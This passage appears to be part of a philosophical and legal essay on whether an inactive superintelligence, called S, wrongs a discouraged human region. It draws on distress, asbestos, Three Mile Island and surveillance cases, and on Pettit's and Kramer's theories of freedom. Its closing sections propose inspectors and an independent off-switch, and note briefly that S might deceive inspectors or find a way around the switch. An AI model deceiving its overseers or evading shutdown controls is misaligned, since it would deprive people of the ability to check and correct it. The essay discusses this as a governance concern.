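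Helen's claim against S fails at the first step because S has done nothing to her, and its only communication was a promise addressed to everyone. The builders announced S, but their announcement, like the father's book, was true and addressed to the whole world. S may have known that some people would be discouraged, but that is not enough without outrageous conduct. Even if S stayed nearby to discourage people, Helen would have to show that staying there counted as conduct directed towards her.

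Helen would also have trouble proving severe distress. She says she hardly thinks about S, and no doctor has diagnosed her with anything. Ruth is disappointed but well enough to teach. Emotional-distress claims depend on how much a person has suffered, but people can lose their ambition or self-trust without suffering much.

### Distress caused by carelessness

To win a negligence claim, a person must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it, and so caused damage of a kind the law recognises. *Risk and Anxiety* (Fordham, 2008) explains that unhappiness, distress and worry about a possible injury have never counted as damage by themselves. A medically recognised psychiatric illness can count, but only in restricted circumstances.

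English law makes it easier to claim if the defendant put you in physical danger. In Page v Smith, a careless driver caused an accident that left another man physically unhurt but brought back an illness from which he had been recovering. The man won because some injury was foreseeable, even though his illness was not. Someone who falls ill because of what happened to another person can usually claim only if they had a close tie to the victim and were near enough to see or hear the accident or its immediate aftermath.

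These rules can be harsh. In a Singapore case Fordham describes, parents reached a hospital after a road accident to find one son dead and the other dying. The court rejected their claim because they had not been at the scene or witnessed the immediate aftermath. The accident still harmed them. A court can refuse to award damages for a harm without denying that it happened or that somebody caused it.

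Helen is much further from qualifying. S is not her employer or doctor, so it has no obvious duty of care to her, and it has done nothing careless. It has not put her in physical danger. There was no accident for her to witness, and she may not have a diagnosable illness.

English courts also generally expect the illness to follow a sudden shock. They have stretched this to cover a parent's grief reaction after 36 hours of medical errors that ended in a son's death, but the region's discouragement built up over five years. Australia's highest court has rejected the shock requirement as "arbitrary and capricious", so this obstacle depends on where the case is heard.

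### Harmless marks on the lungs

In the asbestos cases, people were distressed by what they learned about their own bodies. The England and Wales High Court's *Grieves & Ors v FT Everard & Sons* (2005) concerned ten men whose former employers admitted negligently exposing them to asbestos. The men had pleural plaques, patches of thickening on the membrane around the lungs. Plaques normally cause no symptoms and do not turn into anything worse, but they are a sign that a person has inhaled asbestos, which can cause fatal diseases such as mesothelioma, a cancer.

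Alan Rothwell, for whom the case is named, had worked with asbestos as a laboratory assistant. Doctors saw plaques on his X-rays in 1983 and three times later, but did not tell him because they wanted to spare him needless anxiety. In 2001 he showed his doctor a newspaper advertisement from a firm that handled compensation claims, and the doctor told him about the plaques. After that, whenever he had a cough, he wondered, "Is this the start of it?"

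Rothwell had the plaques for 18 years without worrying about them, and his lungs did not change on the day he found out. If S had been kept secret, it would likewise have discouraged nobody. The difference is that Rothwell was at some risk of disease even while his doctors' silence kept him from worrying.

John Grieves, another of the ten, became seriously ill with worry. He had worked with asbestos in the 1960s and had long feared its effects. Three clear X-rays between 1979 and 1994 reassured him for a while, but an X-ray in 2000 seemed to confirm his fears. He developed irritable bowel syndrome and stopped work, and a psychiatrist diagnosed depression. A chest specialist put his risk of mesothelioma at 5 percent. By the trial his mood had improved a good deal without treatment, apparently in part because he had thought about the specialist's relatively hopeful forecast.

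The trial judge ruled for the men and also awarded Grieves damages for his depression. The Court of Appeal reversed this, and the House of Lords unanimously upheld the reversal in 2007. Fordham explains that the judges did not regard the plaques, the risk of disease or the anxiety as damage, either separately or together.

As she notes, one could object that this assumes the answer, because the dispute was about whether several small harms could add up to a large one. But the judges also had a better argument. The men feared diseases that the plaques did not cause, so the plaques could not be the injury from which their anxiety followed.

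Grieves's depression was a recognised illness, so he did have damage, but he lost because his employers had not owed him a duty to protect him from it. An employer may owe such a duty to an employee it knows to be vulnerable, but Grieves's fears had become definite only towards the end of his employment, more than thirty years before he fell ill. The judges therefore asked whether a person of ordinary fortitude would foreseeably have become depressed, and found too little evidence that one would. His psychiatrist had seen actual or suspected mental health problems in about half of eighty asbestos patients, but had not separated those already seriously ill from those only at risk, and had called Grieves's condition "relatively unique".

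Grieves could not rely on Page v Smith either. The man in that case had reacted to an accident that had just happened, whereas Grieves was reacting decades later to a disease he might never get. Lord Hope said Grieves had been exposed "not to stress, but to risk".

S could not easily argue, as the employers did, that the reaction was unforeseeable, since it could probably have predicted a reaction like Helen's. The builders could make that argument with more justification. But foresight alone doesn't create a duty. Grieves's employers had a relationship with him and had exposed him to a dangerous substance, while S has no such connection with Helen.

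### A railway worker who feared cancer

The US Supreme Court's *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997) is about Michael Buckley, a pipefitter who worked around asbestos for about an hour each working day between 1985 and 1988 and often got covered in insulation dust. He had feared cancer since 1987, when he took a class on the dangers of asbestos. One of his experts put his added risk of death from asbestos-related disease at 1 to 5 percent, and another put it at 1 to 3 percent, but his medical checks had found nothing wrong. The railway admitted negligence.

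Under the law that covered him, a worker could claim for distress if the employer's negligence had caused a "physical impact" or put him in immediate risk of physical harm. An appeals court thought his contact with the dust was heavy and prolonged enough to count as a physical impact. The Supreme Court disagreed, reading the term to cover events like a collision, which can injure someone at once, but not contact with a substance that might make him ill many years later. Such contact, the Court said, upsets a worker "only because the worker learns that he may become ill".

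The US Supreme Court also reasoned that judges and juries would struggle to tell serious claims from trivial ones. Buckley had complained to his supervisors, but he had also kept smoking against medical advice and kept working with insulation when he could have transferred. The Court thought this behavior revealed little about how distressed he was. It also asked how a jury could decide whether someone was reacting reasonably if their risk of death rose from, say, 23 to 28 percent.

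The number of possible claims was another concern. By one estimate, 21 million Americans had been exposed to asbestos at work. If many of them received money for their fear, less might be left for those who later got cancer. The judges admitted they did not know whether this would happen.

Buckley argued that his heavy exposure proved real distress just as well as a physical symptom would. The Court replied that the law in this area permits claims in certain categories, such as those of people who are already ill, and rejects most others, without examining each person's sincerity.

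In a later case, the US Supreme Court allowed railway workers with asbestosis, a lung disease, to claim damages for their reasonable fear of cancer. If two workers were equally afraid of cancer, only the one with asbestosis could therefore recover damages for that fear. Helen has no physical illness that would put her in a category of people allowed to recover, and even if she had one, S would not have caused it.

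### The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, one of the two nuclear reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a serious accident. No dangerous radiation escaped, as it turned out, but the governor advised pregnant women and small children to leave, and many residents left home for several days. The other reactor was undamaged and had already been shut down for refuelling. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the owner, Metropolitan Edison, to keep it shut while regulators considered whether it was safe to run.

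People Against Nuclear Energy, a residents' group, said restarting this second reactor would severely damage people's mental health. It reported anxiety, a sense of helplessness and physical problems such as rashes and worsening ulcers. The group also said people had lost confidence in their community's institutions, and that the area would struggle to attract teachers, doctors and businesses. This part of its complaint most resembles the region's, because it concerns a community that had lost trust in itself.

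The commissioners split two to two over whether to consider the psychological harm, so they heard no evidence about it. One who voted against considering it thought the best way to reduce people's fears was to make sure the plant was safe. The other said Congress had already chosen nuclear power "even if it makes some people uneasy". A commissioner who voted in favor pointed out that no other agency had the authority to deal with the residents' stress.

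The residents then went to a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. In *People Against Nuclear Energy v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1982), Judge J. Skelly Wright ruled for them. He reasoned that the Act covers effects on health, and that these include effects on psychological health. The commission objected that nobody could readily measure distress. Wright answered that the Act tells agencies to find ways to consider values they cannot yet quantify.

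The court left open a later restart but ordered the commission to find out whether the psychological effects were significant enough to need a full environmental statement. The commission would have to study the wider effects on the community only if it prepared that statement.

The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed this decision in *Metropolitan Edison Co. et al. v. People Against Nuclear Energy et al* (1983). Justice William Rehnquist wrote that Wright's argument had left out a requirement. Because the Act is about the physical environment, it covers an effect on health only if that effect is closely enough connected to a physical change. Rehnquist gave the example of residents' relatives elsewhere in the country, who might become ill with worry about the reactor. The restart would be a but-for cause of their illness, but the connection would be too remote for the Act to apply.

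For the residents themselves, the chain was:

restart → risk of an accident → perception of that risk → psychological harm

The restart would also release warm water into the river and increase fog, and the regulators had studied both. But the risk of an accident is not a physical change, because the accident has not happened. The Court called the risk and people's perception of it "necessary middle links" and held that the element of risk made the causal chain too long for the Act to cover. It added that agencies could not easily distinguish between people the risk had made ill and people who simply hated the decision.

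For the region, the chain is:

S exists → builders announce it → people believe them → people compare themselves with S → ambition falls

The graduate who fears that S will break its promise is much like the residents, since she is reacting to something that has not happened and may never happen. Ruth, however, is reacting to the fact that S is already more intelligent than she is. That is not a risk, so the Court's main argument does not apply to her.

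However, a footnote in the opinion covers something like Ruth's case. The US Supreme Court thought the residents objected partly to what the restart would symbolise, and it said that harm caused by a symbol was even further from the physical environment than harm caused by a risk. Ruth gave up because of what S meant for human discovery, and S changed nothing physical in the region, so under the Act she would have a weaker case than the frightened graduate.

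One important limit of the comparison with S is that the residents were complaining about a plan to restart a reactor, not about one that would stay idle. An inactive S is more like the idle reactor, and the closest thing to a restart was the builders' decision to switch S on. The residents said that the possibility of a restart was already worsening their distress and preventing them from recovering. If so, the idle reactor was affecting them through what they knew about it. But the Court had to decide only whether the regulators must study the effects of running it again.

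The other limit is that the Court was interpreting an environmental law to decide what regulators had to study, not whether anyone was responsible for the residents' suffering. The Court compared its test to the rule about "proximate" causes in ordinary lawsuits, but warned that a connection too remote for one purpose may not be too remote for the other. It also said it did not mean to belittle the residents' fears or suggest that the harm could not occur. The decision therefore doesn't show that S is too remotely connected to the region's loss to be responsible for it.

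### Which reasons would apply to an agreement

Suppose the region and S negotiate a new agreement, and the region asks for help with its lost morale. S could refuse for some of the same reasons courts give, but others would make little sense outside a courtroom.

Unlimited claims are mostly a worry for courts. A judge who rules for one discouraged graduate can't control how many others will sue, but negotiators can agree on a limit. For example, the builders could pay for 60 extra research posts for every 1,000 graduates over the next ten years. S might still worry that other regions would ask for the same, but it could consider each request separately.

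Proof would also be less of a problem, because the agreement could use career figures for the whole region and nobody would have to prove her own distress. The two sides would still need to agree on a baseline and allow for people who left research for other reasons.

It would be better to pay for research posts than to compensate people for lost morale. Gordon Storey, one of the men with plaques, told the England and Wales High Court that the lawsuit and the size of the possible award had made his condition seem more serious, while his doctors were playing it down. Another, Joseph Quinn, took the possible award as a sign that his problem was serious. Two witnesses are limited evidence, but their testimony fits Simpson's argument about offence and suggests that compensation can increase the worry it is meant to relieve.

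The idea of ordinary fortitude would still partly apply. Courts use it to decide what a defendant should have foreseen, but negotiators can write down what they expect, so if the agreement mentions people like Ruth, S can't later claim to be surprised by them. The idea also protects people from having to arrange their lives around whoever is most easily upset. Lord Phillips observed in the Court of Appeal, as quoted in the Law Gazette's *Issue of principle*, that one person may make light of a risk that blights another's life. S could therefore fairly refuse terms that depended on the feelings of the most easily discouraged person in the region.

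The best reason in S's favor is that it has not acted wrongfully, and this reason does not depend on the workload of courts. S, which has not been negligent, has a stronger case than the employers in the asbestos cases, who won even though they had been.

The other limits can change much more easily, as events in Scotland show. In 2009 the Scottish Parliament passed a law to reverse the Rothwell decision and let people with plaques sue. The law changed what counted as an injury, but claimants still had to show that an employer's negligence had caused their exposure. That was one reason the UK Supreme Court rejected the insurers' challenge to the law in *AXA General Insurance Limited and others v The Lord Advocate and others* (2011).

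An agreement could make some otherwise innocent conduct wrong. In *Johnston v NEI*, a message to fellow lawyers about the Rothwell decision, Stevens (2007) quotes Lord Scott's explanation that a person who sues for breach of contract has to prove only the breach, not damage. The amount of compensation still depends on what the person lost. Lord Scott thought the claimants might have had an arguable claim that their employers had broken a contractual duty to provide a safe workplace.

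Stevens goes further and argues that such a claim would have been valid. He thinks even a risk of future illness is a real loss with a present value, as shown by what people would pay to avoid it. But he also insists that a loss is not enough unless a right was violated, and he thinks the men's contracts gave them such a right.

If S had agreed to publish a yearly list of untouched questions and then stopped, the region could prove a breach without showing that any graduate was depressed. If S's actual promise is read narrowly, S has kept it, so the region has no such claim.

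## When a power that is never used counts as interference

Because S has kept its promise to do nothing in the region, anyone who accuses it of interference has to argue that a power can interfere with people even if nobody uses it. The European Court of Human Rights has held something close to this since 1978, and Philip Pettit's theory of freedom rests on a related idea.

### A surveillance law that nobody had used on the complainants

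In 1968 West Germany passed a law that let officials open letters and listen to telephone calls to protect the state from serious dangers. Five men, including a prosecutor and a judge, contested this law at the European Court of Human Rights in *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978). They accepted that a state may need to watch some people secretly, but objected that officials did not always have to tell those people afterwards, and that nobody could challenge the surveillance in court while it remained secret.

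The five men had no evidence that anyone had watched them, and the government told the Court that nobody ever had. The Court normally turns away people who object to a law that officials have not applied to them. It made an exception, despite the government's assurance, because this surveillance was secret. If only people who could prove they had been watched were allowed to complain, the state could violate people's rights without anyone finding out.

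The Court then asked whether the law interfered with the men's private lives and correspondence, which Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects. It held that the law interfered with everyone to whom officials could apply it, because its "mere existence" created a menace of surveillance. People who think someone may be listening can't speak freely on the telephone, even if no one is.

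But the men lost, because Article 8 allows a public authority to interfere if it acts lawfully, for a legitimate aim such as national security, and does no more than a democratic society needs. German officials could watch someone only if facts pointed to certain serious crimes and other methods had no chance of working or were much harder. Each order lapsed after three months unless officials renewed it. An independent commission and a board of five members of parliament, including opposition members, supervised the system. The Court found that these safeguards justified the interference.

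### A criminal law that officials rarely enforced

The European Court of Human Rights case *Dudgeon v. the United Kingdom* (1981) concerned a publicly known law that made sex between men a crime in Northern Ireland. Jeffrey Dudgeon, a gay man in Belfast, said that the law's very existence caused him fear and distress.

Between January 1972 and October 1980 there were 62 prosecutions for homosexual offences in Northern Ireland, mostly in cases involving people under 18. As far as the government knew, none involved conduct that would clearly have been legal in England. Even so, the Court held that the law "continuously and directly" affected Dudgeon's private life, because he had to either give up sex with other men or risk prosecution.

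Dudgeon faced a real risk of prosecution. In 1976 police searched his house for drugs, took his diaries and questioned him for about four and a half hours about his sex life. The authorities decided not to prosecute, but they had no stated policy against prosecuting men like him, and a private citizen could also have brought a case. In Scotland, by contrast, the chief prosecutors had told Parliament that they would not prosecute men for acts that were legal in England. The Court did not have to decide whether such a promise would have been enough in Dudgeon's case.

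The government argued that the law protected morals. The Court found this justification insufficient and ruled that the United Kingdom had violated Dudgeon's rights. The existence of a law was an interference in both cases, but only Germany could justify the interference.

Dudgeon's argument does not help Ruth, although her complaint is also about something that merely exists. Dudgeon had to choose between his private life and the risk of prison. Ruth faces no such choice, because S will do nothing to her however long she studies the origin of life.

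### When suspicion is enough

After Klass, according to Woods (2015) in *Zakharov v Russia*, the Court sometimes required complainants to show a reasonable likelihood that the security services had intercepted their communications, and sometimes considered only whether a secret surveillance system threatened them. The Court settled which test to use in 2015, in the case of Roman Zakharov, a Russian publisher. Russian law required mobile phone companies to install equipment that gave the security services direct access to everybody's calls.

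The Court asks whether the law could affect the complainant, for example because it covers every telephone user, and whether people who suspect surveillance have an effective remedy in their own country. If they have no such remedy, the law's mere existence is an interference, and they need not show that they are at any particular risk. Otherwise, they must show that something about their own situation puts them potentially at risk. The law could affect Zakharov and he had no effective remedy, so he did not have to prove that anyone had listened to him, and he won.

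The European Court of Human Rights has since applied these conditions to Polish surveillance laws, as its factsheet *Mass surveillance* (2024) reports, and most recently to undercover officers in *Green Alliance v. Bulgaria* (2026). That case concerned rules that let Bulgaria's security agency place its officers in private organisations without the organisations' consent. An environmental association suspected that it had been infiltrated but had no lawful way to find out. The government suggested that victims could sue the individual officers. The Court found "an air of unreality" in this suggestion, because the victims would never learn that the officers were there.

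In *Green Alliance v. Bulgaria*, the government also gave assurances, saying it used such agents only exceptionally and as a last resort (Vassileva, 2026). The Court still found an interference, and a violation, because the rules lacked even minimum safeguards against abuse. It warned that such broad rules could have a chilling effect on civic participation.

Earlier, when Bulgaria's bar council saw the draft rules, it warned that clients would lose confidence in lawyers if they merely suspected that some were spies. The agency agreed to exclude lawyers in private practice from the rules, which was better than an assurance because it removed the legal power itself.

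The graduate who is afraid that S will break its promise would have a strong case under the Zakharov conditions. S could reach everyone in the region, and no court there can examine what S does or order it to stop. But the Convention restrains governments, and S isn't one. The German, Russian and Bulgarian rules also permitted officials to intrude, whereas S has promised not to. That promise depends entirely on S's willingness to keep it, though, and the Strasbourg judges have not accepted good intentions as enough.

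### The American view of a chill

American courts have been much less receptive. After the 1967 Detroit riots, the US Army began collecting information about political activities that might lead to disorder. Most of it came from newspapers and other publications, and some from agents who attended public meetings. The plaintiffs in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) said that the system's existence discouraged them from speaking and organising, but they did not claim that the Army had done anything specific to them.

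A lower-court judge asked their lawyer what they were afraid of. The lawyer said at one point that the Army might use its list to round people up during some future disorder. At another, he said they were not quite sure what the Army had in mind, and that this was "precisely what causes the chill".

The Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that they could not sue. It agreed that the government can violate people's rights by deterring them without forbidding anything. But in its earlier cases, the complainants had faced a rule, a ban or a demand, such as an oath that teachers had to swear to keep their jobs. The chill had never come "merely from the individual's knowledge" of what an agency was doing, or from fear of what it might do next. *Constitutional Law* (Vento, 1973) summarises the decision as holding that a "subjective" chill was no substitute for a specific present harm or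 the threat of a specific future one. Justice William O. Douglas dissented, calling the Army's power to watch civilians "a cancer in our body politic" (Middle Tennessee State University, *Laird v. Tatum*).

Dudgeon might have passed this test, because he was subject to a criminal ban. The two courts therefore disagree less about him than about Klass and the others, who knew only that officials had the power to watch people and might use it.

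In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether people who had spent money because they feared surveillance could sue. A 2008 law allowed the government to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. Lawyers, journalists' organisations and human-rights groups said it would probably catch their conversations with clients and sources, so they had taken costly precautions to keep those conversations confidential. Another five-to-four majority ruled that they couldn't sue, because a future injury had to be "certainly impending" and people could not create a right to sue by spending money to avoid a hypothetical harm.

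The majority counted five things that would have to happen first. The government would have to target the plaintiffs' contacts, choose this law over its other methods, get a special court's approval, succeed in intercepting the contacts' communications, and catch the plaintiffs' own conversations with them. Suppose, for illustration, that each step had an independent 80 percent chance. The chance of all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so an outcome can be unlikely even when each step toward it is likely.

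The same figures can support the dissent. If a lawyer had ten contacts, and the government had an independent 33 percent chance of catching her conversations with each one, it would have about a 98 percent chance of catching at least one conversation. Writing for the four dissenters in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*, Breyer (2013) said that the harm was not "speculative" and was as likely as most future events that common sense predicts.

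Neither American decision established that the surveillance was harmless or lawful. UC Davis School of Law's *The First of Many Expected Five-Four Rulings at the Supreme Court* points out that the judges in Clapper did not decide whether the 2008 law was valid. Both decisions concerned who may sue in federal court, which is partly about keeping judges out of other branches' work. Woods reports that a judge who agreed with Zakharov said the Supreme Court had "failed to take a step forward" in Clapper.

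Woods observes that when the Strasbourg judges decide whether someone is a victim, they settle at the same time whether Article 8 applies and whether it has been infringed. Article 8 protects people only from "interference", so if the judges had chosen another word for the menace of surveillance, the people under it would have had no case. That gives judges a good reason to use the word broadly, but it is weaker evidence that an unused power interferes with anyone in the ordinary sense.

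### The kindly master

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argues that people are unfree when someone else has an unchecked power to interfere in their choices, even if that power is never used. He calls this domination rather than interference. His best-known example is a slave with a kindly master. The master never beats the slave or gives him an unwelcome order, so the slave may do as he likes all his life. He is still unfree, because he needs his master's permission, which the master could withdraw at any time.

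Pettit holds that one agent can dominate another through physical strength or technical advantage as well as through law. S has an enormous technical advantage. If nobody can stop S from entering the region, the people there govern themselves only because S lets them, however unlikely S is to change its mind.

This could explain a kind of discouragement that involves neither fear nor envy. Suppose a member of the region's parliament has spent years drafting a new constitution. She is sure that S will leave it alone and does not mind that S could write a better one, but she loses heart when she realises that it will last only as long as S tolerates it. She has then suffered morale harm, and her complaint is about S's power.

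Pettit's theory would support her complaint, but not the charge of interference. On his account, an agent interferes with another person by acting, more or less intentionally, to make that person's choices worse. The kindly master has not done this, and neither has S. Pettit separates domination from interference because he thinks each can exist without the other. A fair law, for example, can interfere with people without dominating them, as long as they control the government that makes it.

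### The gentle giant

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think that Pettit exaggerates the importance of unused power. In their view, people's freedom depends on which combinations of actions are open to them and how likely others are to stop them. Most slaves with kindly masters are unfree on this account too. A slave may be able to insult his master or walk into town, but he can't do both if the master would lock him up for the insult.

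Kramer's own example closely resembles the case of S. A gentle giant, much stronger and cleverer than his neighbours, could easily rule them, but he has no wish to and prefers to live alone in the hills. Kramer thinks it would be strange to say that the giant makes his neighbours unfree if there is practically no chance that he will ever trouble them.

Their disagreement with Pettit shows up in a small calculation. Suppose the frightened graduate needs ten years to become a chemist and worries that S will take over the region before she finishes. If there is a 1 percent chance of this each year, the chance that she can finish undisturbed is

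0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

If the yearly chance is 1 in 100,000, it rises to 0.9999. For Carter and Kramer, S noticeably reduces her freedom in the first case and barely reduces it in the second. For Pettit, S dominates her in both cases because it could stop her.

Pettit answers that, on a theory based on probability, a slave could become freer by flattering his master, because flattery makes punishment less likely. But surely nobody gains freedom by flattery. The region could likewise reduce its risk by never doing anything that S might dislike, such as building a superintelligence of its own. Carter and Kramer can reply that the flatterer has not gained much freedom, because he still cannot speak his mind without being punished. Likewise, if S would step in to stop a rival, the region is not free both to build one and to go on governing itself.

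That reply is convincing when the powerful party has preferences that its neighbours must guess at and respect. It is less convincing for the member of parliament, whose constitution depends on S's goodwill even if S has no preference about it. Her complaint seems reasonable, although it is hard to say how much weight it deserves if the goodwill is certain to last. On either view, S has not interfered so far. Pettit calls S's position domination, and Carter and Kramer are concerned with what S is likely to do later.

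### Being beneath someone

The philosopher Niko Kolodny suspects that the slave's real complaint is about rank. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that people have a claim not to be set beneath another person in a social hierarchy. Such a hierarchy can consist of unequal power or authority over one another, or of unequal regard, as when a society treats members of one family as more important than everybody else. The slave is beneath his master even if the master is kind.

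This fits Ruth's case better than anything in Pettit, because being outranked can hurt someone who isn't afraid. But having less ability does not in itself mean having a lower rank. A slow runner is not a fast runner's social inferior unless people give the fast runner power over the slow one or treat the slow one as if she mattered less. If S had no power over the region and nobody there deferred to it, its intelligence alone would not put Ruth beneath it in Kolodny's sense.

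There are two further obstacles. The first is that Kolodny's claims are about being beneath other people, and S is not a person in the ordinary sense, though it is an agent and could perhaps outrank people as a monarch does. The second is that the hierarchies he describes arise among those who live together in a continuing social relationship. S and the region have almost no such relationship, which is one advantage of separation.

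The region could create a hierarchy by itself. Suppose its newspapers begin to describe human scientists as second-rate minds, and its schools stop listening to pupils' ideas because S would have better ones. The pupils would then have a serious complaint about how others regard them, but it would be against the newspapers and schools, for treating cleverness as what decides who deserves to be heard.

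### Fear of power and discouragement by comparison

We can separate S's power from its ability by imagining other neighbours. One is an oracle as clever as S that cannot affect anything outside its sealed vault. Another is an automatic weapon that could destroy the region but is no cleverer than a thermostat.

| Neighbour | Frightened graduate | Member of parliament | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Discouraged | Discouraged | Discouraged |
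| Sealed oracle | Reassured | Reassured | Discouraged |
| Simple weapon | Discouraged | Discouraged | Unaffected |

The court decisions and Pettit's theory cover the people who would be discouraged by the weapon. Klass and the others had reason to watch what they said because someone might be listening, and Dudgeon had reason to be careful because someone might prosecute him. The Americans who lost their cases also claimed to be holding back because of what the government might do, much as the residents near Three Mile Island feared what a reactor might do. None of these cases involved a person who was discouraged because the police were better at something than that person was.

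The Court found an interference because the law forced a choice on Dudgeon. It also accepted that the law's existence had made him suffer, but that suffering came from the law's threat, so his evidence of distress does little to help Ruth. If distress at something's existence had been enough, his opponents could have used the same argument, since many people in Northern Ireland were sincerely distressed at the prospect of legal homosexuality. The Court took their views into account only when it considered whether the law was justified.

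A worry can also involve both power and comparison. A chemist might not care whether S has already solved her problem, as long as she is the first to tell the region. S could prevent that by publishing the answer first, so her twenty years of work depend on S's silence, much as the constitution depends on S's tolerance. Her worry comes from S's ability, but it is about a power that S has not used. Pettit could count that power as domination if he regarded publishing the answer as interference with her choices.

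Ruth wanted to be the first to understand how life began, whether or not anyone heard about it. If S already understands, she has lost that chance and S cannot restore it. No future action by S threatens her, so a court or a republican constitution would have nothing to restrain.

Even someone who calls S's unused power interference would still have to ask, as the Strasbourg court did next, whether it was justified. Justifying it would be harder than justifying the German law, which protected the same people it exposed to surveillance, because the region gets nothing from S. The builders might point to benefits for people elsewhere, but they would also have to show that they could not have achieved those benefits with a less powerful system or better safeguards.

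### What a binding promise would change

If people object to S's power, the natural response is to limit that power. S has promised to stay out, but people in the region cannot check this and could do nothing if S changed its mind. The promise would be better if inspectors could see everything S sends out and there were some way to stop S.

Inspection alone would largely satisfy Carter and Kramer, because good evidence about what S is and what its goals are could show that the risk is tiny. It would not satisfy Pettit, because a slave who reads his master's diary and finds only kind thoughts is still a slave. Pettit would want the region to have control over S, such as a switch that could cut S off from the outside world and that S could not disable.

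The details can follow Strasbourg's list of safeguards. S's supervisors should be independent of its builders. They should have to investigate when anyone who suspects a breach asks them to, and to tell the region about any breach they find. The people who hold the switch could be drawn from both the government and the opposition, as the members of the German parliamentary board were. If the builders alone held it, the region would depend on their goodwill instead of S's.

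It may be impossible to bind S completely, because something far cleverer than its inspectors might deceive them or find an unforeseen way around the switch. Any powerful institution poses the same problem to a lesser degree. A security service can deceive a parliamentary board, and the Court accepted in Klass that no system can rule out abuse by a dishonest official. It looked at how likely abuse was and what safeguards existed. By that standard, a well-designed promise could resolve most of the complaint about S's power, even if a small risk remained.

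Inspections would not help Ruth, who never doubted S's word. They might even make things slightly worse for her, because each published report, while reassuring the frightened graduate that S was still keeping out, would remind Ruth that S was still there. The region could reduce this problem by giving the full reports to its parliament and publishing only a short notice unless the inspectors found a breach.

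A binding promise would also help to show how many people are like her. Suppose research careers per 1,000 graduates rose from 140 to 155 after the inspections began, and nothing else had changed. About 15 of the missing 60 would then have been staying away because of what S might do. Some of the other 45 might still distrust the inspectors, but the main explanation for their absence would have to be comparison with S or causes unrelated to S.
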